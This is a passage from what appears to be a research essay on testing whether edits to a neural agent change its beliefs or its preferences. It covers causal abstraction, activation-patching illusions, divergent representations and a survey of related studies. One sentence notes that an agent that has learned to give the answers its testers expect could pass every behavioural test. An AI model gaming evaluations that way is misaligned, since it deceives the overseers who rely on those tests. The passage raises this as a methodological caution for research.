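Each test also needs several wordings. Yamin and colleagues presented the same costs in eight ways, including as insurance, bets and guaranteed payments, with the same correct choice each time. After training, models made more mistakes on versions they had not practised, but few extra mistakes on new subjects. When the whole type of presentation was new, some models still got between 16% and 43% of decisions wrong. An edit could likewise work only for the phrases used to make it, so the final tests should include wordings and tasks that played no part in designing it.

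These tasks should be no harder than the originals, because an agent that has become less capable can look as though it no longer cares about its goal. Arghal and colleagues dealt with this by changing the layout of their grids but not the difficulty. For the depots, researchers could swap the names and mirror the map.

### Matching the network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers assign each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations. In an interchange intervention, they copy the activations for a variable from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the proportion of these interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

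A simple algorithm for choosing between the depots has two variables: where the medicine is and which crate the agent wants. In the first run, the medicine is at North and the agent wants medicine. In the second, the medicine is at South and the agent wants blankets. The agent chooses North both times.

| Copied from the second run into the first | Choice the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | North |
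| Where the medicine is | South |
| Which crate the agent wants | South |
| Both | North |

This pair of runs is useful because copying either variable alone should produce "South", an answer that neither run gave, whereas a patch that only carried over the second run's answer would produce "North". Unlike the behavioural tests, this test can also distinguish a changed preference from a reversed decision rule, but only if researchers already know where the network represents its preference.

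Finding the right part of the activations is the hard step. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a mapping to find a small set of directions, called a subspace, where swapping the activations produces the answers the algorithm predicts.

### How patching can mislead

The training can succeed by finding a route that the network doesn't normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 when the medicine is at South and −1 when it is at North, but no later part of the network uses it. The second is 0 in both cases, but would make the agent choose South if it rose to 1. The activation is therefore (−1, 0) in the first run and (1, 0) in the second.

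Now patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by √2 along this direction, so the patched activation is

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second number has risen to 1, and the agent chooses South. The direction seems to represent the agent's belief about the medicine, although in ordinary use neither number affects the choice.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a real language model. They also show that patching one direction is nearly equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes, which could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that these cases are discoveries about how networks spread information across many neurons, not illusions. On either view, the patch changes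 the choice, but its success doesn't show that the network normally forms its belief there.

In this example, copying the whole activation would reveal the problem, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves the choice unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend always comparing the effect of a learned direction with that of the whole activation, because the direction's effect is often larger. On movie reviews, a direction learned for Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, the rest must contribute −2. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole instead of to make the desired answer as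 likely as possible.

Patching can also create activations that the network would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which all natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from a centre. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. The researchers found that three common methods shift activations away from natural ones. These shifts are harmless if later layers ignore them, but they can also activate normally dormant parts of the network. The combination test is especially vulnerable to this, because two edits that are each harmless might together produce an activation that neither would alone.

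Matching a network to an algorithm is uninformative if the mapping between them is very flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can take any form, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The proof assumes conditions they consider reasonable, such as that different inputs always produce different activations.

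One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". With a flexible mapping, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy, though they had learned nothing. A mapping this flexible could also find separate beliefs and preferences in a network that has neither.

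Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this result, but real networks may store some information nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They prove that a perfect mapping exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. It is therefore reasonable to test the mapping on depots and goods that it was not trained on, and to try the same procedure on a network with random weights. If the procedure also succeeds on the random network, its success on the trained one is little evidence of how the trained network works.

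### What the protocol assumes

Even if an edit passed every test, the conclusion that it changed only beliefs or only wants would depend on three assumptions. The prize in the bets must be worth the same to the agent in every state, the agent must accept the stated odds in the gambles, and the descriptions of the certain outcomes must leave out nothing the agent cares about. Agreement between several measures makes it less likely that one of these assumptions is badly wrong, but a single error could affect every measure. For example, an agent that had learned to give the answers its testers expected could pass every behavioural test.

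The protocol also assumes that the model has separate beliefs and wants. A cached-value learner has no credence about the crates and no separate value for medicine. If its preference for South were edited, seeing inside the crates would not change its choice, so the result would correctly match that of the decision-step edit in the table.

### Which parts researchers have tried

Several studies have run parts of this protocol, though usually for other purposes.

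| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | Beliefs, with synthetic documents | Reports, tasks that depend on the claim, resistance to challenges | Choices between certain outcomes |
| Gilg and colleagues | Choices between tasks, with steering | Preferences, compared with random directions | Credences under steering |
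| Højmark and colleagues | Goals, with training, and beliefs, with documents | Behaviour for each combination | A broad check of other beliefs and preferences |
| Yamin and colleagues | Costs, in the prompt | Credences and decisions, across wordings and subjects | An edit to the model's own preferences |
| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | Reasoning text and activations | Beliefs, values and decisions, estimated separately before the edits | An activation edit that reliably redirects the agent |

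In their earlier work on medical diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues inferred a model's preferences from its decisions and the probabilities it reported. Doing this before and after a belief edit would show whether the inferred preferences had changed. Zhou and Ackerman's matched pairs of prompts would also test whether an edited preference affects anything besides the model's choices. If the depot agent had really come to prefer blankets, it might write a better funding request for blankets than for medicine.

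Højmark and colleagues' models would be a good starting point because they already combine a chosen goal with an editable belief. Researchers could ask each version what every authority wants, before and after the documents, and have it choose between outcomes stated as certain, such as a satisfied user and a high score from the grader. Adding these two tests would provide the measurements needed to fill in the matrix.
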